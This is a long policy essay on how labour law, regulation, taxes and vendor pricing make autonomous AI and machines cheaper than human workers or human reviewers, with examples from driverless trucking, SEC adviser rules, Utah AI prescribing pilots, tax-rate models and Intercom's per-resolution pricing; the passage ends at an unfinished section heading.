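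When a person rides in a truck that drives itself, whether the limits on driving hours apply depends on that person's role. Aurora's system is "Level 4", which means that within defined conditions it can drive, and pull over safely if something goes wrong, without human help. After the February announcement, Overdrive asked John Sova, a roadside inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, whether the limits would apply to the observers Aurora then had on board. He said they would not, because an observer has no interaction with the vehicle. The limits would apply to a safety driver, who is there to take over when needed.

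| Who is in the truck | Can that person take over? | Do the driving limits apply? | Time for the Phoenix run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | Yes | Yes | About 25.5 hours |
| Safety driver | Yes | Yes | About 25.5 hours |
| Observer | No | No | About 15 hours, plus short breaks |
| Nobody | – | No | About 15 hours |

The burden therefore depends on whether the person can intervene. A company can keep someone in the cab for 15 hours without breaking the driving limits as long as she has no control over the driving. If she can use the brakes, the company must stop the truck for 10 hours or pay for a second safety driver. *T* is therefore close to zero for an observer, but equals the full cost of the rest or the relay for someone with real human direction over the truck.

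The distinction makes sense because a safety driver who has watched an empty road for 14 hours is in no condition to take over. Sova's reading is an inspection specialist's opinion, not a ruling by the federal regulator, but Aurora understood the rules the same way. It told Overdrive that its observers did not have to follow driving-time limits, although the rules for on-duty time still applied to them because they held commercial licences. Company policy gave them lunch and toilet breaks, which Aurora expected to become unnecessary once the trucks ran without observers.

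The observers were there because Paccar, which built the trucks, asked for them a couple of weeks after Aurora launched its service with empty cabs in May 2025. Aurora responded by buying trucks from another manufacturer. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that on July 22, 2026 the company introduced a fleet based on International's LT model with nobody in the front seats. A roadside-assistance employee sometimes rides in the back. Aurora says this person is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving". On Sova's account, that is also why the employee falls outside the driving limits.

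Aurora's driverless fleet is still small. TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that 25 trucks were operating in late July, only a handful of them the new model, with a couple of hundred expected by the end of the year. Aurora's revenue that quarter was $2 million and its loss was $270 million. Paccar's chief executive said the same week that Paccar did not yet plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak, a competitor of Aurora, had finished 93% of the safety case for its driverless launch by September and was aiming for the end of the year.

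Aurora's observers were already outside the driving-hours limits, so the rule does not explain their removal, which saved their wages and a few short stops. Aurora's whole business is building a truck that needs no driver, and it would surely have done so under any rest rule. The rule matters more to a company that is less sure of its software and wants someone on board who can stop the truck. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that California began permitting tests of heavy autonomous trucks in August, and that the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, are suing over the regulations. Kodiak's first produce runs in the state, between Fresno and Los Angeles, used the more cautious arrangement, with a safety driver at the wheel, but that trip is short enough that the driving limits do not interfere.

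### Triangles, beacons and the rules still to come

Another federal rule used to favour keeping a person in the truck. When a truck stops on the road or the shoulder, its driver has ten minutes to set out reflective triangles or flares at fixed distances, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. FMCSA (2024), the federal regulator of trucking companies, refused a request from Waymo and Aurora to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The next year, it allowed the lights under a series of temporary waivers.

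The evidence from the first waiver is thin. According to Aurora's figures in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles in three months, and their beacons flashed for nearly 10 hours in total without a fault or a collision. Ten hours is too short to reveal much about a rare kind of crash. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, its own and one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that Waymo funded.

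On October 7, 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption. Under the conditions listed in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026), the beacons must come on within five minutes and have backup power, the truck may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and the operator must report certain accidents within five days. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, objected that the tests covered too narrow a range of weather, light and roads. Other groups worried about curves, hills and trailers that hide the lights. The agency concluded that the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles, partly because nobody has to walk into traffic to place them.

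That last argument applies equally to human drivers, who must still walk into traffic. Aurora had suggested that the agency consider extending the exemption to ordinary trucks, but it covers only Level 4 vehicles. Eligibility depends on the truck's equipment, and Aurora's application noted that a Level 4 truck would qualify even with a human driver present. The exemption therefore removes a penalty on driverless operation and gives Level 4 trucks a small advantage over conventional ones, but a carrier gains nothing more from it by removing the person from a Level 4 cab.

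The agency is also preparing general rules for automated trucks. According to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026), the national strategy that the Department of Transportation released on September 3 describes these plans but doesn't change any regulation, and driving hours are among the open questions. Exempting an empty truck from rest requirements is easier than deciding how they should apply to a person aboard who can intervene occasionally, or to one who helps from an office. In 2023, the agency asked whether driving limits, drug tests and medical standards should apply to remote assistants who advise a truck but don't steer it. If the limits end up covering only those who can take control, companies will have the same reason to withhold control from their remote staff.

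### The price of employing people

A truck driver's rest is one of many costs of employing a person. In *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), the employment law scholar Cynthia Estlund calls automation "the ultimate exit" from the costs and risks of human labour. American law requires employers to pay a minimum wage and overtime and to insure workers against injury, and it makes them liable for discrimination. Larger employers must also offer health insurance or risk a penalty, and employers owe payroll tax. Each of these makes a person more expensive relative to a machine.

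Estlund compares automation with outsourcing, an older way to avoid the duties of an employer. For decades companies have moved cleaners, drivers and warehouse staff to contractors, partly for this reason. Reformers responded by trying to make the company at the top responsible for its contractors' workers too. That works reasonably well against outsourcing, because somebody still owes the workers their wages. It does nothing about automation, and Estlund thinks it makes the problem modestly worse, since a company that can no longer avoid its duties by hiring a contractor has more reason to buy a machine.

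Estlund proposes separating what workers are entitled to from who pays for it, rather than cutting protections until people are cheap enough to compete. Only the employer can pay a worker for her hours, keep her workplace safe and refrain from discriminating against her, so those duties must stay with the employer. Public funds could pay for health insurance and paid family leave.

The difference is large for health insurance. In 2025 American employers paid an average of about $20,000 a year towards a family policy, according to a survey by the health-policy organisation KFF. For a worker on a salary of $50,000, that adds 40% to what she costs, and an employer using software doesn't have this expense. If the government paid for her insurance out of general taxation, *T* would fall by $20,000 and she would still be insured. Cutting the benefit would lower *T* by the same amount, but she would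 bear the loss.

That arithmetic may overstate how much employers would save. Lawrence Summers argued in 1989 that when workers value a benefit their employer has to provide, they accept lower wages in exchange. Much of the $20,000 may therefore have come out of the worker's pay already, in which case moving the cost to taxpayers would raise her wages over time and leave her about as expensive to employ as before. The argument is weakest for people near the minimum wage, whose pay can't fall to make room for the benefit, so Estlund's proposal would do most to reduce the incentive to automate their jobs. The effect also depends on which taxes replace the premiums, because a tax on wages would put the burden back on employment.

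Her case against cutting protections doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute. Suppose a job costs $45,000 a year, of which $10,000 comes from legal protections. If software can do it for $40,000, abolishing the protections saves the job. If the software costs $20,000, abolishing them still leaves the worker without a job. As the price of software falls, more jobs fall into the second case.

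Strong dismissal laws slow the automation of existing jobs but encourage firms to use software for new activities. If an employer would owe a reviewer €15,000 in notice and severance, replacing her with software must save more than that to be worthwhile. The same €15,000 also counts against creating the post in the first place, because the employer may one day have to pay it. Both effects are weaker in most of the United States than in Europe, because employers there can dismiss workers without notice or severance.

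### Overtime for work a machine could do

Professional status also affects what a worker costs, because American employers don't owe overtime to practising lawyers. David Lola, a lawyer in North Carolina, reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency for $25 an hour, usually working 45 to 55 hours a week. He looked for search terms, sorted documents into categories others had defined and drew black boxes over confidential text. He sued for overtime, arguing that none of this was the practice of law.

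A trial court dismissed Lola's claim, but the Second Circuit revived it in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015). Practising law in North Carolina requires at least some independent legal judgement, and by Lola's account he had provided "services that a machine could have provided". Both sides agreed at the hearing that someone whose tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. The case later settled.

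At time and a half, Lola's ten extra hours in a 50-hour week would have added $125, or 10%, to his weekly pay. Employers owe no overtime for software, so the ruling makes people more expensive in the tasks where they are easiest to replace. It may also weaken a legal barrier to replacing them, because if sorting documents by fixed criteria isn't legal practice, the laws that reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers don't stop a program from doing it alone.

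The ruling is not a binding precedent, and it decided only that Lola's claim could go ahead. Later in 2015 a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim against the law firm Quinn Emanuel from a document reviewer who had used some legal judgement. A firm can therefore avoid paying overtime by giving its reviewers more discretion, which is a rare case of labour law rewarding human direction. The phrase "a machine could do entirely" is also less useful now than in 2015, when it described keyword searches and simple classifiers. Read literally today, it would cover much of what Skadden's partners do, but courts are unlikely to conclude that such work is no longer the practice of law.

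### Charging for synthetic performers

Unions can try to cancel the price difference by contract. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, won a clause on "synthetic performers", computer-generated characters that look like human actors but aren't recognisable as any real one. A producer who wants to use one in a role that a person would otherwise have played must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, but the clause sets no price. Ahead of the 2026 contract talks, the union's leaders discussed a fee for each use, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress presented to the film industry in 2025.

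The right size for such a fee depends on its purpose. Suppose an actor earns $1,200 for a day's work and the producer pays another $250 into her pension and health plans, while a synthetic character costs $500 to generate for the same scene. The $250 is the extra cost that the labour contract adds to hiring a person, so an equal fee on the synthetic character would bring *T* to zero. The producer would still save $700 by using the synthetic character and would probably still not hire the actor. The fee would have to reach $950 to protect her job, and a fee that large would favour people rather than treat them equally.

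Fees like this have a long history, and in both music and shipping they compensated workers for a technology that still spread. American musicians refused to make records from 1942 to 1944 because recorded music was replacing live bands. The record companies eventually agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund that hired musicians for free concerts. Congress restricted employers' payments to unions in 1947, so the fund had to move to an independent trustee. Dockworkers on the East Coast have received royalties on shipping containers since the 1960s.

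An actors' fee would also bind only producers who have signed the union's contract, so an advertiser who hasn't signed could generate a whole commercial and owe nothing. Some of those advertisers are covered by a New York law that took effect in June 2026, which requires advertisements to disclose synthetic performers. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. These sums are trivial for a national campaign, though some advertisers may mind the label more than the fine.

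### Financial advice without a human adviser

Driving limits and overtime rules protect people but also make them more expensive to employ. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, by contrast, refers to automation directly. Most investment advisers who manage less than $100 million must register with individual states instead of the SEC. Since 2002 the SEC has made an exception for advisers who work through an interactive website, where clients enter their age, income and goals and software produces the advice.

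The original exception let an adviser serve up to 14 clients a year by means other than its website, such as meetings or telephone calls. In March 2024 the SEC abolished that allowance and gave advisers until the end of March 2025 to comply. The website must now be working at all times, apart from brief outages, and its software must generate all the advice the firm gives its clients.

The SEC had a reasonable motive for the amendment, because its examiners had found firms claiming the exception without a functioning interactive website. Some of them apparently wanted to call themselves SEC-registered. But the amendment also affected honest firms that gave most clients automated advice and talked to a few. A firm can now lose its eligibility over one conversation about a client's own portfolio.

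Staff may still write and test the software, choose its general investment strategy and help a client who can't log in, but they may not produce, alter or add to the advice for a particular person. Suppose the software tells a nervous retiree to put nearly all his savings into shares. An employee who notices may correct the program for everyone who gives similar answers. If she rings him to suggest something safer, she has given him individual advice and put the firm's registration at risk, even though the firm has a duty to act in his interest.

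The value of the exception depends on where the clients live. An adviser generally has to register in a state once it has six clients there. But a separate rule lets a small adviser that would have to register in 15 or more states register with the SEC instead, however much its staff talk to clients. The website exception therefore matters mainly to firms that would otherwise register in 14 states or fewer, and to start-ups that don't yet know where their clients will be. Suppose registration costs $2,000 a year in fees and legal work for each of ten states, and federal registration costs $10,000 a year. *T* is then $10,000 a year, which could deter a small firm from hiring a part-time planner whose conversations with clients would bring in $8,000 a year more than she costs.

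Large firms can ignore this rule. An adviser with more than $100 million under management registers with the SEC anyway and can combine software with as many human planners as it likes. The rule therefore affects the small firms that could most easily arrange a few personal conversations, and its total effect on employment is probably small.

### Prescribing in Utah

Prescribing medicine normally requires a licence that takes a person years to earn, but a Utah state office can agree to relax such rules for a company while it tests an AI system. In a pilot that began in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone.

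A second pilot, which began on October 5, goes further because the software issues new prescriptions. The company, Nolla Health, treats acne, and its system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards, then checks a weekly sample from that point on.

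Finishing the stages can save a lot of money. Suppose a review takes three minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, or $7.50. Reviewing the first 500 patients costs $3,750, but reviewing 100,000 patients a year would cost $750,000. Nolla gets most of that saving only after doctors have reviewed the system's work. It may also keep a doctor on every case for longer than the state requires, and would lose only the money it pays the doctor. A small online investment adviser that did the equivalent would lose the basis for its federal registration.

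The thresholds count patients, however, and a count says less about safety than it may seem to. If doctors find no serious error in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

3 ÷ *n*.

After 100 patients the true rate could be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes mean a rash or a wasted month, but it would be far too high for blood thinners. A state that extended the scheme to riskier drugs would need to keep the same sequence of stages and make them longer. The weekly sample keeps adding evidence. If doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and find nothing seriously wrong, the upper limit falls to about 0.3% after a year, provided the system hasn't changed and the doctors look closely enough to notice a mistake.

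## Taxes on wages and tax relief for software and machines

Estlund lists payroll tax among the costs of employment. American employers and workers each pay 7.65% of most wages towards public pensions and health care, and workers also owe income tax on those wages. A company that buys a machine pays no payroll tax on it and can often deduct the full price from its taxable profit in the first year. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that this combination leads firms to automate work that people could do at a lower real cost.

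### Measuring the two tax rates

An *effective tax rate* is the share of the return on labour or capital that taxes take after all deductions. For labour, Acemoglu and colleagues compared what a job costs the employer with what it is worth to the worker. They added the full 15.3% payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10%. They also counted part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance as a loss, because studies suggest that workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents. For a worker with a $45,000 salary and benefits that cost $5,000, taxes on her salary come to $11,385, and the benefits are worth $1,750 less to her than they cost. The total is 26% of the $50,000, close to the paper's average of 25.5%. The estimate rises to 33.5% if it includes the welfare payments that people lose when they find work.

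The tax on capital falls on the return from an investment. If a project earns 5% a year and its investors keep 4.5%, the effective tax rate is 10%. This rate depends heavily on when the firm can deduct the cost of the investment. Tax law traditionally spread the deduction over several years because a machine loses its value gradually. An immediate write-off, also called bonus depreciation or full expensing, lets the firm deduct the full cost at once. At a corporate tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 4%, deducting a $100,000 machine in ten yearly instalments saves tax worth about $17,000 today, while deducting it immediately saves $21,000.

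That extra $4,000 can cancel the corporate tax on an ordinary investment. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on equipment that wears out within a year and produces goods worth $105,000. The write-off saves $21,000 in tax, so the firm puts in only $79,000 of its own money. It then pays $22,050 in tax on the proceeds and keeps $82,950. Its return is 5%, the same as it would earn with no tax. The government still collects money from unusually profitable projects, but the tax no longer discourages those that barely break even.

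Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the tax rate on investment in equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to about 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall before 2017. They calculated separate rates for equipment, software and buildings, and for investments funded by shares or loans. Loans lower the rate because firms deduct the interest. The calculations use the tax that corporations actually paid instead of the official rate, and include the tax that shareholders and lenders owed on their income.

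### Where machines take over from people

The model ranks all the tasks in the economy from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Firms use machines up to the point in the ranking where a machine and a worker cost the firm the same, and people after it. A lower tax on capital, or a higher tax on labour, moves that point further towards the tasks that suit people best.

The researchers then looked for the tax rates that would raise the same revenue with the least harm. Governments should generally tax more lightly whatever people are quicker to withdraw when taxes rise. Economists measure this with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which supply grows when the share people keep after tax grows by 1%. The paper uses 0.7 for labour and 0.65 for capital. It also assumes that frictions such as wage bargaining keep employment too low, and sets their size at 15%, based on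 the lasting drop in earnings that people suffer after losing a job. If *k* is the best tax rate on capital and *n* the best rate on labour, then

*k* ÷ (1 − *k*) = *m* ÷ 0.65

*n* ÷ (1 − *n*) = *m* ÷ 0.7 − *f*.

Here *m* reflects how much the government needs the revenue, and *f* corrects for the frictions. In the paper, *m* is about 0.236 and *f* about 0.115, which gives best tax rates of 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labour. With the same *m* but without *f*, the labour rate would be about 25%. Nearly all of the difference between the two rates therefore comes from the assumption that employment is too low to begin with.

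Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. Workers' share of national income would rise from 56% to 56.78%. Welfare would rise by much less than employment, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, partly because people who work more give up free time.

At these rates, a separate tax on automation has no benefit in the model, because prices already reflect the costs of labour and capital to society. Such a tax helps only if politics, or the fear that investors will move their money abroad, rules out the full reform. The last task a firm automated saved it almost nothing, since the machine cost nearly as much as the worker. Returning that task to a person reduces output very little and creates a job when there are too few.

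| Policy in the model | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | – |
| Best rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% |
| Automation tax and a new capital rate | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% |
| Automation tax and a new labour rate | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% |

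With an automation tax of 10.15%, firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. Unlike a general tax on robots, this tax spares machines in work that clearly suits them. Those machines make the remaining workers more productive, so the model combines the automation tax with a lower general tax on capital.

The size of the employment gain is less certain than its direction. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), which summarises the draft the economists presented that March, gives a gain of 6.5% and best tax rates of 9% for labour and 22% for capital. The published estimate of the gain is more than a third lower.

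### A costlier machine that wins

Suppose a worker would do a task for $100 after tax. At a tax rate of 25%, the firm has to pay $133 for her to receive that much. A machine could do the task using $120 worth of resources, and a 5% tax raises the firm's cost to $126. The firm saves $7 by buying the machine, although the economy uses $20 more in resources than if the worker had done the task. The tax adds $33 to the cost of the worker and $6 to the cost of the machine, so *T*, the autonomy advantage, is $27. Tax changes the decision only if the machine's cost before tax is between $100 and about $127. If it is below $100, the firm would choose the machine even without taxes.

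The example simplifies the tax on capital, which falls only on the investors' return, not the machine's whole cost. If $100 of the $120 covers wear and tear and only $20 is return, a 5% tax adds about $1 and *T* rises to $32. Even a 25% tax on the return would add only $7, and the machine would still be cheaper at $127. Equal percentage rates on labour and capital therefore don't impose equal burdens.

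Another simplification, which works in the opposite direction, is leaving out the tax on the wages of the people who built the machine. If $60 of the machine's price went to them and they took home $45, its real cost is $105, and the waste shrinks from $20 to $5. As with employers' health insurance payments, part of the tax on wages may also come out of workers' pay. The full model lets wages adjust.

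### The 2025 tax law and rented AI

By the beginning of 2025, firms could write off only 40% of the cost of most equipment in the first year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored the full write-off for property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA*. Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the effective rate for corporations at 3.3% on equipment and 1.8% on software, compared with 22.1% on commercial and health buildings. The earlier 5% figure comes from a different method, so these rates don't show that the new law lowered it. Software bought entirely with borrowed money has a rate of −23.3%, so the tax system subsidises it. Research and development has a rate of −47.2%, because firms deduct the cost at once and can also claim a tax credit. Much of that subsidy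 pays researchers' salaries, though their inventions may replace other workers.

Most deployers pay a supplier for AI by the month or by the token (a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes). They deduct the bill as an ordinary expense in the same year, just as they deduct wages, so the immediate write-off for equipment gives them no direct advantage. The company that owns the chips gets the write-off and may pass some of the savings on in lower prices. At an interest rate of 4%, deducting the chips over five years instead of immediately would raise their cost by about 3%. If chips account for half the price of the service, a $40,000 AI bill would rise by about $600.

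For rented AI, the only remaining tax advantage comes from the tax on wages. The reviewer in the earlier examples earns $40,000, and her employer owes another $3,060 in payroll tax but no similar tax on its AI bill. Her own payroll tax and a 10% income tax take a further $7,060, which leaves her $32,940. *T* is the full $10,120 if she would insist on that take-home pay whatever the tax rate, and zero if she would accept whatever is left after tax. While her salary is fixed, only the employer's $3,060 counts, which isn't enough to make the employer remove a reviewer whose margin is $10,000.

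Other taxes can outweigh this advantage. A British employer pays national insurance of 15% on salary above £5,000, which comes to £5,250 on a £40,000 salary. The value-added tax on a £40,000 AI subscription is £8,000. Most businesses can reclaim that tax, but a bank generally can't reclaim the tax on purchases for its lending business. For that work *T* is −£2,750, so the tax system favours the employee.

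### Objections to the estimate

The Tax Foundation, a research group that supports lighter taxes on investment, rejects the claim that American tax law favours machines. Replying to Acemoglu and his co-authors in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson points out that firms have always deducted wages in full, so an immediate write-off only gives equipment the same treatment. Muresianu makes the same argument about the 2025 law in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, and adds that most long-lived assets are still treated less favourably than wages.

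The argument is right about the company's own income tax, and it applies even more clearly to rented AI. But wages are also subject to payroll tax and personal income tax, which deducting the salary does not refund. The firm can deduct both the reviewer's salary and the AI bill, but it still owes $3,060 more if it employs her.

Watson also cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that average taxes on labour were only slightly higher than those on capital in 2018. But average rates include the tax on unusually high profits, and that tax has little effect on whether a firm buys a machine that barely pays for itself. Watson makes this distinction when he defends write-offs. Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* objects that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40%, and that the government taxes company profits twice, once in the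 company and again when shareholders receive them. However, a reviewer earning $40,000 pays far less than the top rate. Acemoglu and colleagues did count shareholders' taxes, but only on the roughly 37% of corporate shares that households held directly in 2018. They assumed that the rest bore no further tax.

The economist Eric Zwick, commenting on the paper when it appeared, questioned its elasticity of 0.65 for capital, citing an earlier study of temporary write-offs that found values between 6 and 14. If capital responds that strongly to taxes, taxing it does more harm. Acemoglu replied that a single firm may find capital easily while the total that savers supply changes much less. Under the paper's formulas, with its other figures unchanged, a 10% tax on capital is too low only if the elasticity is below about 2.8, and a 5% tax only if it is below about 5.9, so neither rate would be too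 low at any value in the range Zwick cited.

Zwick also noted that capital markets have frictions. When Acemoglu and colleagues assumed the same 15% friction for capital as for labour, the gains fell by about half. The other commentator, Lawrence Katz, suggested that labour-market friction has shrunk as American workers have lost bargaining power. He added that firms with foreign competitors may have to automate to keep any jobs in the country.

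There is good evidence that American taxes fall more heavily on an ordinary worker's pay than on a break-even machine. The evidence for the 4.02% figure is much weaker, because the figure depends on elasticities and frictions that economists still dispute.

### Slower write-offs and taxes on machines

Congress could make firms deduct the cost of equipment more slowly. Acemoglu told Brookings that this would remove an artificial incentive to automate while leaving the decision to private firms. But it would raise the cost of machines that help workers, and it would affect firms that rent AI only through the prices their suppliers charge.

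Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 targets the suppliers by denying the immediate write-off to equipment in data centres that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, unless the building has a high environmental rating. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Nearly all of that would come early, and the bill would lose money from 2034, because firms would claim the same deductions later. The bill doesn't specify how to measure the 20%, so a data centre that uses 15% of its chips but 30% of its electricity for AI might or might not lose the write-off.

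The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider set out a wider range of options in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018). They suggested denying deductions for automation, giving tax breaks to firms that employ people, and charging firms that lay off workers because of automation, on the model of unemployment insurance. They also proposed an extra tax on companies whose profits are high relative to their wage bill. This tax would not require defining a robot, but it would also fall on a company that owns a valuable patent and has never replaced anyone, and a supermarket that replaced its cashiers but made little profit might owe nothing.

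A tax on automation has to define what it taxes. An advocate named Kidd told Fortune (2026) that states should tax each task a robot takes over, and gave the example of a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot. A tax of about $2.14 an hour would match the employer's payroll tax on her wages, but saving her job would take $26 an hour, enough to raise the robot's cost to her wage. It is also unclear what the hotel would owe if it opened a new wing that robots had cleaned from the start, or if the housekeeper kept her job and used the robot for the floors.

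Katz doubted that tax officials could tell which investments replace workers, even within a category such as software. He wrote that driverless trucks might seem to displace drivers for a small saving, but cheaper and faster freight could open new markets and create local jobs. Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases. Consultants already help companies reclassify parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment to write them off at once.

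### Token taxes and the cost of a reviewer

A tax on tokens would not require governments to decide which workers AI has replaced. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose charging it at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce it through the same infrastructure they would use to oversee computing power, and that the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, not the one that hosts it. But a tax on sales alone would miss firms that run free models on their own computers, because they buy no tokens.

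*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from three House Democrats, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also suggested a tax of 3% of revenue, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would accept a 10% tax on its token use. Casar argues for the bill by pointing to the payroll tax that firms save when they automate a job. If suppliers passed on the whole tax, a 3% rate would add $1,200 to a $40,000 AI bill, less than half of the $3,060 in payroll tax that an employer owes on a salary of the same size. A 10% tax would add $4,000, which is more than the payroll tax.

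A tax this low may raise money without changing many decisions. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* warns that raising revenue conflicts with discouraging AI use, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also raises less money. Taxing what firms buy from each other can also tax the same value several times, for example when a design agency pays tax on its AI, an advertiser pays the agency, and a shop pays the advertiser. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would therefore distinguish AI services that people consume directly from AI that firms use as productive capital. Taxing only the first group would avoid the repeated tax but exempt most of the AI that replaces employees.

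Token taxes have a more basic weakness as a way to keep humans directing AI. A firm that has a person review its AI's decisions buys roughly as many tokens as one that lets the AI decide alone, so the tax raises both firms' costs by about the same amount and gives neither a reason to hire or keep a reviewer. The tax favours a human reviewer only if the firm would otherwise use a second AI system to check the first. Slower write-offs for data centres have the same weakness.

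Lower payroll taxes make a human reviewer cheaper to employ. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, suggested that fixing the imbalance between taxes on workers and machines could work better than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS. Modelling by Acemoglu and colleagues supports cutting labour taxes. In their simulation, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01%, at a cost of $162,851 in lost revenue per job. Spending the same money on labour tax cuts would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job.

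A narrower option is to subsidise training. Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, objects that tax law makes it easier to invest in machines than in the workers who must learn to use them. A House bill that Osmonbekov describes would give firms a credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The full credit would offset most of the payroll tax on the reviewer, but the firm would have to spend more than $8,000 on her training to receive it.

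A payroll tax cut would require other revenue, because the tax pays for most of Social Security and part of Medicare. Raising that revenue through another tax on wages would defeat the purpose, as it would with Estlund's health insurance proposal. Muresianu favours a value-added tax for other reasons, but this tax would also fall largely on labour, since firms can deduct what they buy from suppliers but not what they pay their staff. It would still help more than an income tax on wages, because retired people and others who live on savings would pay it too.

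## Public contracts and private prices that pay more for unattended work

A token tax costs a firm about the same whether or not a person reviews its AI's decisions, but some prices depend on whether a person is involved. A software company may charge for answering a customer only if no employee had to step in. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays more when software reads an eye scan than when a doctor does.

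A contract rewards a firm for leaving people out if it pays less when a person helps reach the same result. Paying for results does not do this by itself. If a city pays a contractor $20 for every parking appeal it decides correctly, the contractor will choose between a clerk and a program on cost and accuracy. If the city pays the $20 only when no clerk worked on the appeal, a contractor that uses a clerk pays her wage and loses the $20.

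### Paying for each resolved conversation

Under *outcome-based pricing*, the buyer pays the vendor for each finished result, not per user or per hour. For example, Fin, an AI customer service agent that the software company Intercom launched in 2023, costs $0.99 per outcome. The main kind of outcome is a "resolution", in which Fin answers and the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. Twenty-four hours of silence counts as leaving. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. The buyer pays nothing if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to an employee.

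Des Traynor, Intercom's co-founder, says in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) that the company charges only when Fin did the work properly. The price is also easy to sell because, as Intercom's staff explain in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, buyers often know what an employee costs them per resolved question and compare Fin with that.

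Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 conversations a month, and each one that reaches its staff costs $6. Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%, which leaves 33% for the staff. The table compares that month with one in which only 20% reach the staff.

| | 33% handed to staff | 20% handed to staff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations Fin resolves | 6,700 | 8,000 | +1,300 |
| Shop pays the vendor | $6,633 | $7,920 | +$1,287 |
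| Shop pays for staff time | $19,800 | $12,000 | −$7,800 |
| Shop's total cost | $26,433 | $19,920 | −$6,513 |

If Fin really solved the extra 1,300 problems, both sides gain. But some of those customers may have stopped replying because they gave up. The shop saves about $5 on each extra conversation. If losing a customer costs it $50 in future profit, it is worse off once more than 130 of the 1,300 leave for good. The vendor keeps its $1,287 unless customers come back to the conversation to complain.

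This price rewards the vendor, not the shop, for keeping staff out. Passing a conversation to an employee saves the shop the $0.99 fee, so the fee alone makes the shop's autonomy advantage, *T*, slightly negative. The shop automates because $0.99 is much less than $6, and it would automate under almost any pricing scheme. But the vendor designs the software, including how readily it offers customers a person and how it recognises frustration. The shop can limit the vendor's influence by reading the transcripts and setting its own rules for when Fin must hand over to an employee.

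Fin's definition of success has also become broader. The buyer now pays $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a hand-off to a person. For a large refund, for example, Fin might collect the order number and photographs and then pass the case to an employee for approval. The vendor still earns its fee when the buyer wants a person to make the decision, which brings the pricing closer to rewarding good work whether or not a person is involved. However, the hand-off is free if the buyer puts the same instruction in its general escalation rules instead of in the procedure.

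### Charging for each person who logs in

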